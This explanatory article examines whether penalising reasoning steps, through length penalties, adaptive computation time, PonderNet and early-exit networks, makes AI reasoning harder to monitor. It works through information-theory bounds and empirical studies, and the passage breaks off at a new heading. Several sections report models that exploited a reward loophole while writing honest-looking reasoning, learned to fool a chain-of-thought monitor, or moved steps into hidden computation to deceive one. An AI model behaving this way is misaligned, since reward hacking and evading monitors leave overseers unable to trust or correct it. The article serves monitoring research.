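# Does penalising reasoning steps make AI reasoning harder to monitor?

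## What counts as a reasoning step, and what a monitor can learn from it

Many AI systems work out an answer through a series of intermediate steps, and some can use more steps on one input than on another. Extra steps often improve the answer, but they also take time and money, so developers may train the system with a step penalty, which penalises each step it uses. A person or a second AI model can also read the steps to check what the system is doing, for example whether a coding model is solving the problem or just copying in the answers that the tests expect. If the penalty leads the system to use fewer steps, the reader may lose information needed for that check.

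### Updates, layers and tokens

A neural network is a long formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training. It turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, applies a simple function to the results and passes on a new list. The lists passed between layers are the network's hidden states. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same update to its hidden state, so it can run for a few updates or many.

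Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), then add that token to the input for the next pass. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a standard transformer, information from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through this text. A long enough serial calculation therefore has to pass through the text. Latent reasoning is computation that stays in hidden states and never becomes text.

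A step is one unit of sequential computation, and the unit depends on the system. It may be a recurrent update, a layer, a loop through a set of shared layers, a written token, or one evaluation by the numerical solver inside a continuous-depth network. Removing one token therefore saves a very different amount of sequential computation from removing one layer. Even "layer" is ambiguous, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, because it is unclear whether a small rescaling operation should count as one. They instead count the longest chain of elementary operations in which each has to wait for the one before. For a toy network with two hidden layers of four units each, that chain is at most nine operations long. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, the upper bound is 4,490 operations per written token at the maximum text length, and for the 27B version it is 11,662.

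They define opaque serial depth as the longest such chain between two points that a human could read. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose counting tokens as readable if the model learned them from human-understandable material, nobody has since added outputs that lack a human-understandable meaning, and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Ordinary later training doesn't change whether tokens count, so they still qualify after aggressive length penalties, even if the text has become illegible in practice. The researchers chose this rule deliberately because they want a number that developers can work out before training begins. A depth figure therefore cannot show whether a step penalty makes a model harder to monitor.

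### The price of a step

Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss small. The task loss measures how wrong the answers are. A step penalty adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × N

Here N is the number of steps and λ is the penalty per step, which the developer chooses. If λ is 0.01, ten extra steps reduce the total loss only if they lower the task loss by more than 0.1. The methods differ mainly in what N counts and in how the network learns to stop, which researchers call halting. In adaptive computation time, a method for recurrent networks, the penalty is called the ponder cost. When N counts the tokens in a chain of thought, it is a length penalty.

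Penalising reasoning steps appeals to developers because each step uses processor time, which adds up over the many queries a widely used model answers. Sequential steps also delay the answer, and more hardware cannot fully remove that delay because a step that needs the previous result has to wait for it.

The formula rewards a step only for improving the answer, so a step that just helps a reader follow the calculation is penalised with no offsetting reward. When N falls, the network may still do the same underlying calculation within the remaining steps.

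### Traces and the people or models that read them

A trace is any record of the intermediate computation that a monitor can read, whether text or hidden states. The monitor may be a person or a language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the now common practice of having a language model review an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

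Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a given property of a system's behaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it more broadly as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That is a reasonable aim but hard to measure, so experimenters pick a particular property and test whether a monitor can predict it, as OpenAI did for the evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score depends on both the monitored model and the monitor's set-up, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes explicit, so changing the monitor can change the result even if the trace stays the same.

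A chain of thought is faithful if it states what actually influenced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists faithfulness separately from readability and from the monitor's success at catching harmful behaviour. That separation is right, because one can be present without another. A chain of thought in fluent English can omit the hint that produced the answer. A complete record of hidden states cannot misreport the computation, because those states are part of it, but a monitor may have no idea how to read it.

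So we can ask three things about a trace: whether it contains the information, whether this monitor can extract it, and whether the information concerns the property the monitor is looking for.

### Measuring what is there

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between a reasoning trace and the toss is one bit if the trace reveals how the coin fell, and zero if the odds are still even after reading the trace.

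Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply this to chains of thought. They write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the output and Y for the property that the monitor wants to predict. They assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, as it does when the question is whether a finished program cheats on its tests. Then:

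I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is the information the chain of thought gives about the output beyond what the prompt already shows. The right side splits that information into a part about the property and a part about everything else in the output. Neither part can be negative, so if the left side is zero, the chain of thought adds no information about the property, and even a perfect monitor gains nothing by reading it. Non-zero mutual information between chain of thought and output is therefore necessary for monitorability, but it is not sufficient, because all of it may be in the second part. For example, reasoning that only settles which sorting algorithm a program will use gives information about the output, but it doesn't help a monitor detect cheating if the choice of algorithm has no bearing on whether the program cheats.

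How much information a monitor needs depends on how often it has to be right. For a yes-or-no property with even prior odds, Anwar and colleagues calculate a minimum of 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. A trace could therefore lose much of its information about the property and still support a rough warning, though hardly a reliable one.

Real monitors do worse than the ideal monitor discussed so far, and in the same analysis, the shortfall has two sources. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict what output will follow from the reasoning, perhaps because the model has come to use words with private meanings. Elicitation error is the monitor's failure to judge the output correctly even when it knows what the output will be. Together, the two errors set an upper limit on how far the monitor can fall below the ideal. Anwar and colleagues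 expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current language models, which are still poor at hiding messages in their reasoning. Using the model as its own monitor removes the information gap but not elicitation error.

In their experiments, the chain of thought left out important information even when training put no pressure on it to do so. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a loophole: any negative answer earned the same reward as a correct one. When the monitor's judgement didn't affect the reward, the model ended up exploiting the loophole about 99% of the time. Its chain of thought looked like honest working, and a monitor was right about the exploit only 32% of the time. The researchers then added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged free of cheating. The model could have earned this reward by working honestly, but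 it learned to fool the monitor instead, and the monitor's accuracy fell to 6%. When the researchers also rewarded mutual information between reasoning and output, the monitor's accuracy was 94% and the model exploited the loophole about 1% of the time.

That last accuracy figure can mislead, because with so little cheating left, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored about 99%. The fall in cheating is the stronger result. Their coding experiment has the same problem with accuracy. Training on the task reward alone gave 92% monitor accuracy and a 96% cheating rate, so a monitor that always reported cheating would have done slightly better without reading anything. The useful measure is improvement over guessing, which is why the theory compares a monitor that reads the chain of thought with one that sees only the prompt.

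### Information about the wrong thing

A monitor may also be used to find out why a model gave its answer, which the output alone often does not show. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on a difficult medical-diagnosis task. They used only cases where the model clearly relied on its chain of thought, giving the diagnosis in question less than 1% of the time without it. They compared answers with and without a particular fact about the patient. If a model reaches a diagnosis in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have made the difference in at least a fifth of the runs that included it and reached the diagnosis.

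By that measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence. The method gives only a minimum count and can't identify which answers were influenced, but that is enough to show that a chain of thought can be necessary for the model's answer and still omit the information the monitor was looking for.

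Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model can use the fact without mentioning it because doing so takes so little computation, perhaps a single pass through the layers while the text deals with something else. They expect chains of thought to become monitorable for properties that need many consecutive passes of their own, provided that no other pressure has distorted the text. This is still a hypothesis. If it is right, a step penalty could make monitoring harder even when the model still needs a chain of thought, by teaching it to handle the monitored property in fewer passes.

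### Cutting a trace and retraining the model

If a developer stops a trained model's reasoning early or keeps only part of its record, the trace is truncated, and the remaining steps are unchanged. Training a model to use fewer steps produces a compressed trace, in which the remaining steps may also have changed.

Anwar and colleagues prove that adding material to a trace, with the old material left in place, never makes an ideal monitor's predictions worse. It follows that removing material, as truncation does, never makes them better. This holds only if the monitor is predicting the same property in both cases. If stopping early changes the answer, a monitor judging whether the answer is honest is now judging a different answer. The result also holds only for an ideal monitor, so a real one may do better with a shorter text if the missing part was confusing.

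No such guarantee covers a compressed trace, because the new trace is not a piece of the old one. In one experiment, the same group rewarded a small Qwen model for solving simple equations while making a monitor believe it would fail. The average response fell from about 150 tokens to about 100 as the model left out steps and did them internally. It still solved almost 60% of the equations, and the monitor rejected nearly all of its reasoning. The model was rewarded for fooling a monitor, not penalised for length. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training for short reasoning can also discard information that a monitor needs.

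A small example shows what retraining can and cannot preserve. A system has to find the parity of four random bits (whether the number of 1s is odd). It reads one bit per step and writes the running parity to a trace, 1 for odd and 0 for even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the trace is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last entry is the answer. The monitor sees the trace but not the input. The first entry equals the first input bit, so the trace carries one bit of information about that input bit.

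If we retrain the system with a penalty of λ per step and let each step take in up to three new bits, it needs at least two steps. It could learn to record the parity after the second and fourth bits. The answer is then still always right, the penalty drops from 4λ to 2λ, and the trace for the same input is 1, 1. The monitor can tell from the first entry that exactly one of the first two bits is a 1, but each is equally likely to be the 1, and the final entry does not help. The trace therefore carries zero bits of information about the first bit. A monitor that needs only the parity of the first two bits has lost nothing, because the first entry records it.

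The system could equally have learned to record after the first and fourth bits, or after the third and fourth. The table shows how many bits of information each trace carries.

| What the monitor wants to know | Recorded after bits 1, 2, 3, 4 | After bits 2, 4 | After bits 1, 4 | After bits 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of the first two bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
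| The fourth bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity of all four (the answer) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three two-step systems have the same task loss and penalty, so the training objective does not favour any of them. The system that training happens to find determines which monitor is less effective.

Retraining can even add information to a trace, which deleting entries cannot do. For example, a system that records after the second, third and fourth bits produces a three-step trace with no information about the first bit. If it learns to record after the first and fourth bits instead, the trace shrinks to two steps but now includes the first bit.

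## Adaptive computation time and PonderNet

The parity system was an invented example, but Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained real networks to find parity under a step penalty. His method, adaptive computation time (ACT), lets a recurrent network choose how many updates to spend on each input. Researchers still compare new methods against it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) compares a newer method with ACT on seven reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a network learns by trial and error. The newer method used fewer steps on all seven tasks and earned about the same reward as ACT on five.

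These networks produce no written reasoning, so a monitor can observe only the number of updates and the intermediate hidden states. A step penalty could affect the two differently.

### The halting unit and the ponder cost

An ordinary recurrent network makes one update for each item in a sequence, such as each character of a text. ACT lets the network make several updates before it moves on to the next item. At each extra update, the network receives the same item again, with a flag that shows whether the item is new or repeated.

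After each update, an extra output called the halting unit turns the hidden state into a score between 0 and 1. The network adds up these scores and stops as soon as the total reaches a threshold, which Graves set at 0.99. With a threshold of 1, the network could never stop after a single update, because the function that produces the scores never reaches 1.

Call the number of updates N. The remainder, R, is whatever the earlier scores leave over:

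R = 1 − (the sum of all the scores except the last)

The network then carries a weighted average of its intermediate states forward to the next item. Each state's weight is its score, except for the last state, which has weight R so that the weights add up to 1. The answer is an average of the intermediate outputs with the same weights. Averaging the states assumes that a blend of two hidden states represents a blend of what each one represents. Graves thought this assumption fairly harmless, partly because training tends to move nearly all the weight onto one update.

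The ponder cost of an input is N + R. It replaces N in the earlier formula for a step penalty, and Graves's time penalty, τ, replaces λ:

total loss = task loss + τ × (N + R)

The ponder cost of a sequence is the sum of the ponder costs of its items. The developer wants a smaller N, but N is a whole number, so the tiny weight adjustments made in training usually leave it unchanged. R changes smoothly, so training treats N as fixed and lowers R by raising every score except the last. Eventually the running total reaches the threshold one update sooner, and N drops.

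Suppose the correct output is 1 and the outputs after each of three updates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows what happens if the penalty raises the halting scores and nothing else changes.

| Halting scores | N | R | Ponder cost | Weights | Averaged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.4, 0.55, 0.8 | 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.4, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.35 |
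| 0.5, 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the running total is 0.1, then 0.4, then 1.2, so the network stops at the third update. In the last row, the total passes 0.99 at the second update. The ponder cost has fallen from 3.6 to 2.5, but the output has moved away from the correct answer, so the task loss pushes the scores back down. The size of τ determines where these two effects balance. For the network to be accurate with only two updates, training has to change the updates themselves, so that the second already gets close to 1. The trace is then compressed rather than truncated, because its two states differ from the first two of the original three.

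Graves also tried penalising the expected number of updates, treating the scores as probabilities of stopping. The networks learned to keep this number low while continuing to compute. They set the first score just below the threshold and kept later scores at zero until a final update, which put almost all the probability on the first update. They then made the numbers in the final state so large that this state dominated the average despite its tiny weight. A monitor that relied on those probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the network had nearly finished after one update.

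### How long Graves's networks pondered

Graves tested ACT on four artificial problems and on text from Wikipedia, with 20 networks for each value of τ. On the artificial problems, τ ranged from 0.0001 to 1. The networks could make at most 100 updates per input (20 for addition), but after training they used far fewer.

In the parity task, each input was a list of 64 numbers, presented all at once. Between 1 and 64 of them were 1 or −1, and the rest were 0. The network had to report whether the number of 1s was odd or even. Without ACT, it could make only one update and was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With penalties of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of updates rose roughly linearly with the number of nonzero inputs. When the penalty was too high, the number of updates stayed about the same for all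 problems, and errors rose steeply with difficulty.

The number of updates also varied widely among networks with the same low penalty, so there must be many correct ways to do the task, some faster than others. Graves speculated that higher penalties make networks work out the parity of larger chunks of the input at each update and then combine the results. The invented parity system did this, but Graves did not look inside the trained networks to check whether they did too.

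The logic task required a network to apply a chain of up to ten logical operations to each input. Without ACT, networks got about 20% of sequences wrong. With ACT and a time penalty τ of 0.01 or below, they got almost none wrong. At higher penalties, they made only one update per input and behaved like networks without ACT. The number of updates rose gradually as the number of operations increased from five to ten. But some networks used more than ten updates on inputs that required only one operation, so a monitor that took a high count as a sign of a hard problem would have misjudged the easiest inputs.

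Addition showed the clearest relationship between the number of updates and the difficulty of the problem. ACT networks learned to add sequences of numbers with up to five digits perfectly at every penalty tested, and in most of them the number of updates rose roughly in line with the number of digits. The most heavily penalised networks used about one extra update per extra digit, as an efficient method of long addition should. Here the penalty probably made the update count easier to interpret, because it removed updates unrelated to the length of the numbers.

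The gains required more computation in the sorting task. Networks had to sort between 2 and 15 numbers. ACT reduced the error from around 12% to around 6%, but the best networks with ACT did about nine times as much computation as those without it. Most of the extra updates came near the end of the list, presumably when the network made most of its comparisons.

ACT hardly improved accuracy on Wikipedia text, where the network had to predict the next character, but the pattern of updates was still informative. The networks made extra updates at the spaces between words and more still at commas and full stops, perhaps to prepare a prediction about the next word or clause. In one passage with two long identification numbers, the prediction error was high throughout the numbers because the digits were unpredictable, but the network made no extra updates on them. Graves hoped that the update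 count might therefore help to separate structure from noise, which prediction error alone does not do. The published examples of this pattern come from a single network with a single penalty, so they do not show how it changes as the penalty rises.

### Reading the intermediate steps

*Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation* (Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2016) used ACT in a network whose steps people could inspect. The network took two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classified the premise as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. At each step it used attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes to the next calculation. The paper shows these weights in a diagram for every step, next to the classification the network would have given if it had stopped there.

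In one example, the network started with the wrong classification and corrected it after several steps. In another, about a bird on a line, the researchers interpreted the attention as showing that the network first established that there was a bird and then that it was standing on the line. In a third, the final answer alone would have shown that the network was wrong, but not that it had chosen narrowly between two classifications or that it would have been right if it had stopped after one step.

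On a standard set of sentence pairs, the network took five steps on average and reached 82.7% accuracy. Versions with a fixed number of steps reached 76.2% with two, 81.7% with four and 81.0% with eight. A simpler attention model built for comparison beat them all, reaching 83.8% with fewer than half as many parameters. The strongest argument for the adaptive version was therefore that it made the intermediate steps visible.

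That view falls short of a test of monitorability. The researchers chose the examples and already knew the right answers when they interpreted them. They did not test whether anyone could predict the network's mistakes from the attention diagrams, or compare diagrams from networks with different ponder costs. They did find that the network very rarely took just one step, even under the stronger penalties they tried, so at least within that range the penalty did not eliminate the sequence of steps.

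### PonderNet and its prior

Choosing τ was difficult. Graves reported that the networks were quite sensitive to it, and Neumann and colleagues found that the best setting changed when they altered another part of the model. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced ACT's running total with a probability distribution over stopping points.

At each step, a PonderNet network produces an answer and the probability that it will stop there if it hasn't stopped already. If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 1 over three steps, it stops at the first step with probability 0.2 and at the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves 0.4 for the third. In use, the network decides whether to continue by making a random draw at each step. It gives the answer from the step where it stops, without averaging across steps.

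In training, PonderNet computes a separate loss for the answer at each step and weights it by the probability of stopping there. ACT instead averages the answers and computes the loss on that average. Someone reading the trace can therefore treat an intermediate answer in PonderNet as one the network might give, whereas in ACT it may be only part of the average.

Banino and colleagues also changed the penalty. They chose a geometric prior, which is the distribution that results from having the same chance of stopping at every step. If that chance is 0.2, the probabilities of stopping at the first three steps are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and the average number of steps is five. The training loss then includes a penalty for departing from this distribution:

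total loss = expected task loss + β × KL(network's stopping distribution, prior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The developer chooses β and the prior.

PonderNet's penalty is lowest when the network's stopping points match the prior, whereas ACT's ponder cost is lowest when the network stops immediately. Under the prior with an average of five steps, PonderNet still penalises a network that always stops at the first step, because its divergence from the prior is 2.32 bits. A network that always stops at the fifth step has a divergence of 3.61 bits. One that spreads its stopping points exactly as the prior does has a divergence of zero, even though it also takes five steps on average.

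The two penalties are more similar than this suggests. For a network with a fixed stopping point, each extra step under this prior adds the same 0.32 bits, as a fixed penalty per step would. The difference comes from the reward for spreading out the stopping points. In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) had already used a geometric prior without that reward, because they wanted a single best number of steps for each input. This left an ordinary penalty on the expected number of steps. They described ACT as an improvised approximation to their model, and the two methods gave a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy on a standard image-classification test.

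Their experiments also bear on which states a monitor would have to read. They could stop their networks as soon as the halting probability passed 0.5 and use only the state at that point, with almost no change in results. When they did the same to networks trained with ACT, accuracy dropped by at least 5%. Training had left the weight spread over more than one update, although Graves had expected it to move nearly all the weight onto one. A monitor that read only the last state of such a network would miss part of what went into the answer.

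PonderNet solved the parity task more accurately than ACT and with fewer steps. Banino and colleagues also trained both methods on inputs with up to 48 relevant bits and tested them on longer inputs, with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate on these, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet used about five steps on the longer inputs, nearly twice as many as on inputs within its training range.

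PonderNet was also less sensitive to its settings than ACT. With a prior averaging ten steps, the network still settled on about three, and it failed to solve the task only when the prior averaged roughly one step. ACT succeeded with only a few values of τ, and even then results varied greatly between runs.

On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, PonderNet had an average error of 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, a language network that used ACT. Both solved all 20 tasks, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161. In a third experiment, networks had to infer that A went with C after being shown that A went with B and B with C. PonderNet was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the Universal Transformer and 98.3% for a network designed for the task.

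*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that a PonderNet-style network learned binary addition less reliably than one that used reinforcement learning to decide when to stop. The PonderNet-style network's results depended on the order of the training data, and it often ended up stopping at almost the same step every time, even though the training objective included a term meant to prevent this.

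### The step count as a signal

A step penalty can make the step count more informative, even though it reduces the number of steps. Graves noted that a network with no penalty tends to ponder each input "for as long as possible", because that postpones the risk of making a mistake. If every input then gets the maximum number of steps, a monitor can't learn anything about the input from the count. The same is true if a heavy penalty forces every input down to one step. The count can be informative only between these extremes, when some inputs get more steps than others.

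None of these researchers measured the information in the count, so this is an inference from how the method works, but it follows quite directly from the definition of mutual information. An ACT network makes no random choices, so the information that the count gives about the input equals the uncertainty in the count before the monitor sees it. If half of all inputs get two steps and half get four, the count carries one bit. If all inputs get the same number of steps, it carries zero bits, whether that number is 1 or 100. A moderate penalty would therefore add information to a network that always uses the maximum, by making the count vary.

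*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) reported step counts that fit this pattern. Wu, Heo and Tan trained small language models that could run the same group of layers up to eight times for each token, using seven weights on ACT's ponder cost. At the two lowest weights, 0.0001 and 0.003, almost every token got all eight loops. At 0.1 and above, every token got exactly one loop, except at the strictest stopping threshold. The number of loops varied appreciably between tokens only at 0.01 and 0.03.

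A developer could easily miss such a narrow range. Going from almost eight loops to one made the model's predictions worse by about 0.05 bits per byte of text, roughly a fifth of the gap between the smallest and largest models that Wu and colleagues trained. A developer who mainly wanted to save compute might accept that, and would then lose whatever they could have learned from the loop count.

The same penalty can also make one count more informative and another less so within a single network. In *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016) added ACT to an image classifier with four blocks, each made up of three-layer units. Each block had its own halting scores and could skip its later units. The table gives the average number of units each block used, with the standard deviation across images.

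| τ | Block 1 (3 units) | Block 2 (4 units) | Block 3 (23 units) | Block 4 (3 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 0.0 | 17.9 ± 2.8 | 3.0 ± 0.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 0.0 | 13.7 ± 2.7 | 3.0 ± 0.0 |
| 0.005 | 3.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 5.9 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 3.0 ± 0.0 |

With a weak penalty, blocks 1, 2 and 4 always ran in full, so their counts were useless to a monitor, while block 3's count varied a good deal. As the penalty rose, block 3's count varied less, and the counts for blocks 1 and 2 began to differ between some images. The standard deviation of a whole-number count limits how much information it can carry. For block 3, this limit falls from about 3.5 bits at the weakest penalty to about one bit at the strongest.

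Graves's remark that networks without a penalty use the maximum number of steps does not always hold. Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, added ACT to MAC, a recurrent network that answers questions about images and normally runs for 12 steps. With no ponder cost, it averaged only 3.2 steps. Changing the ponder cost made little difference, and even the ACT version that used the most steps gave the simplest types of question at least three steps and the hardest no more than five. Graves's own range of penalties didn't include zero, so his remark describes a tendency at best. The step count can also be fairly uninformative for other reasons, such as a halting unit that has failed to learn.

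Eyzaguirre and Soto's own method did respond to the penalty. The number of steps it took varied strongly with the type of question, although it received no information about which types were harder.

PonderNet's step count can also vary without giving a monitor any information about the input. This happens if β is so large that the network's stopping distribution matches the prior on every input, because the count then changes from run to run only through random draws. Wu and colleagues found something close to this when they combined PonderNet's training loss with a very strong prior. Their models stopped at a fixed cumulative probability instead of drawing at random, and every token ended up with practically the same number of loops. The almost fixed stopping points in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* are harder to interpret, because the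 count would be very informative if they differed between inputs but worthless if all inputs shared the same one.

Even an informative step count may carry information that is irrelevant to monitoring. Figurnov and colleagues made the most direct comparison between step counts and an outside measure, using a version of ACT that gives each position in an image its own count. Maps of these counts tended to highlight objects, and the researchers tested how well the maps predicted where people looked. The maps scored 84.6% and 84.7%, where 50% is chance, but only after the researchers had combined them with a map that favoured the centre of the image. The centre map alone scored 83.4%, so the step counts contained some information about where people looked but added only about one percentage point.

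A step count can show where a network did more work, but it doesn't directly show what the work was. It would help detect cheating only if cheating tended to take an unusual number of steps. PonderNet took more steps on unfamiliar parity problems, which suggests a more realistic use: warning that an input differs from those in training. But Graves's logic networks spent a long time on the easiest problems, so such a warning would need testing on each network before anyone relied on it.

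### The states that remain

A higher penalty leaves the monitor fewer intermediate states to read, even when it makes the step count more informative. In the worked example, the number of states falls from three to two.

Fewer states do not necessarily contain less information. Each step in the invented parity system recorded only one bit, so losing a step lowered the limit on what the trace could hold. A hidden state can hold much more. Graves's parity networks had 128 hidden units, so a single state could in principle preserve all 64 numbers in the input. A higher penalty seems more likely to make the information harder for a monitor to extract than to remove it. If higher penalties do make a network process larger chunks, a monitor that looks for the running parity after each small group of bits will find fewer of those results in separate steps. This too is an inference, because Graves's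 account of the chunks was speculation.

Eyzaguirre and Soto argued that penalising steps makes them easier to understand. They compared the attention of the standard 12-step MAC network with that of their penalised version. Many of the standard network's steps repeated earlier operations or were padding, such as attention to punctuation. In the example they displayed, the last two steps were similar in both networks. Only one of the other ten had been necessary, and the penalised network had removed the rest.

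Their method differs from ACT. During training, the network runs all its steps and is penalised according to how much the later ones can still change the answer. In use, it stops once no remaining step could change which answer ranks first. Stopping early therefore shortens the trace without changing the chosen answer, while the training penalty affects what the network does in the steps before it stops.

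The claim is plausible, because removing padding could well help a person with limited time, but the evidence for it consists of illustrations. The researchers also compared a standard network with one that had both a penalty and a new stopping mechanism. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they would have had to show the attention of their own network without it. They also did not measure whether people understood the shorter sequence better.

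None of the studies discussed here tested a monitor, and nobody appears to have published such a test on ACT or PonderNet networks. It would not be difficult to run. Researchers could train the same network with several penalties, give a monitor the intermediate states from each version, and have it predict something specific, such as the parity of the first half of the input. They would also need to test a monitor given only the step count, and compare both results with those of a monitor given only the input and the answer.

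## Early-exit networks

ACT and PonderNet networks repeat one update and learn when to stop. Most networks instead have a fixed stack of different layers. In an early-exit network, each layer counts as a step. If an input doesn't need the whole stack, the network can answer from an intermediate layer without running the layers above it.

### Heads, losses and thresholds

A network normally computes its answer from its last hidden state only. A prediction head converts that state into a probability for each possible answer. An early-exit network has extra prediction heads at earlier layers, and each gives its own answer from the hidden state at its layer.

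Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added such heads to three image classifiers. They trained the heads and the main network together on a weighted sum of the losses at all the exits:

total loss = w₁ × (loss at exit 1) + w₂ × (loss at exit 2) + … + wₙ × (loss at exit n)

The developer fixes these weights in advance, whereas in PonderNet, Banino and colleagues weighted each step's loss by the network's own probability of stopping at that step.

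The sum can act like a penalty for using layers, even though it contains no such term. Suppose a network has three exits, each with a weight of 1/3, and the loss at each exit is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the network is right from the first exit onwards, the total loss is 0. If it is right only from the second exit onwards, the total is 1/3, and if only the last exit is right, it is 2/3. Each extra exit the network needs adds 1/3 to the loss, as a step penalty would. Training reduces this loss by changing the layers, so the states a monitor reads may change as well.

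In use, BranchyNet runs the layers in order and computes the entropy of the probabilities at each exit. Entropy is low when one answer has nearly all the probability. If the entropy is below that exit's threshold, the network gives the answer and stops. If this doesn't happen at any earlier exit, the answer comes from the last layer.

The savings depended heavily on the task. A small network for recognising handwritten digits stopped at its first exit on 94% of images and ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor, with accuracy unchanged at about 99.2%. A 110-layer network for classifying photographs ran 1.9 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%, and 45% of the images still went through every layer. Teerapittayanon and colleagues also found that giving the early exits more weight made the later exits more accurate, so adding exits had evidently changed the network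 itself.

Bolukbasi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Neural Networks for Efficient Inference*, kept the original network unchanged and trained only the rule for when to exit it. The rule minimises average running time while keeping the extra errors below a limit that the user sets. They trained the decision at the deepest exit first and worked backwards, because whether to stop at an earlier exit depends on what would happen later. This made two standard image classifiers 20–30% faster with a modest loss of accuracy. They achieved a larger speed-up, 2.8-fold, by choosing between separate small and large networks.

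Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly penalised computing time, but the penalty affected only the rule for when to stop. The layers kept their original weights, so an early exit produces a truncated version of the full network's trace. BranchyNet has no explicit penalty on computing time, but its training can change the network's internal states even for an input that runs through every layer.

### When the network stops below the probe

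Many later methods replace entropy with a confidence score, often the probability of the top answer, and stop when it exceeds a threshold. For example, a 12-layer network might have exits after layers 4, 8 and 12, with confidence of 0.70, 0.92 and 0.97 on some input. A monitor reads the network's internal states at layer 10 using a small classifier called a probe.

| Threshold | Network stops after | Answers available from exit heads | What the probe receives |
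|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Layer 4 | 1 | Nothing |
| 0.9 | Layer 8 | 2 | Nothing |
| 0.95 | Layer 12 | 3 | The state at layer 10 |

The developer can change the threshold without retraining. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.6 removes the states above layer 4 and leaves those in the first four layers unchanged.

At a threshold of 0.9, the network never computes the state at layer 10, so the probe has nothing to read. Layers 9 and 10 would have computed that state from the one at layer 8, so any information it would have held about the input is already at layer 8, though perhaps not in a form the probe can read. The developer can extract it in two ways. One is to train a new probe at layer 8, which works if a small classifier can find the relevant information there. The other is to run layers 9 and 10 just for the monitor, which gives up part of the computation saved by exiting early. This takes more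 computation in a language model, because those layers also use the states of earlier tokens, which may also be missing.

How much the loss matters also depends on what the monitor is used for. Layers that never ran cannot have influenced the answer, so a monitor used to find the cause of that answer misses none of the relevant computation. But a monitor used to check the prompt for attacks may well have lost the layers where an attack would be easiest to detect.

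A more cautious stopping rule can give the probe its evidence back. *SpecBound* (2026) treats high confidence in shallow layers as often spurious and scales it down. The method divides the scores behind the probabilities by

T = 1 + α × (1 − layer / total layers)

so the correction is strongest near the bottom and disappears at the last layer. If the 12-layer network is choosing between two answers and α is 1, the three confidences become 0.62, 0.86 and 0.97. At a threshold of 0.9, the network now continues to layer 12 and the probe receives its state.

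### Exits for each token

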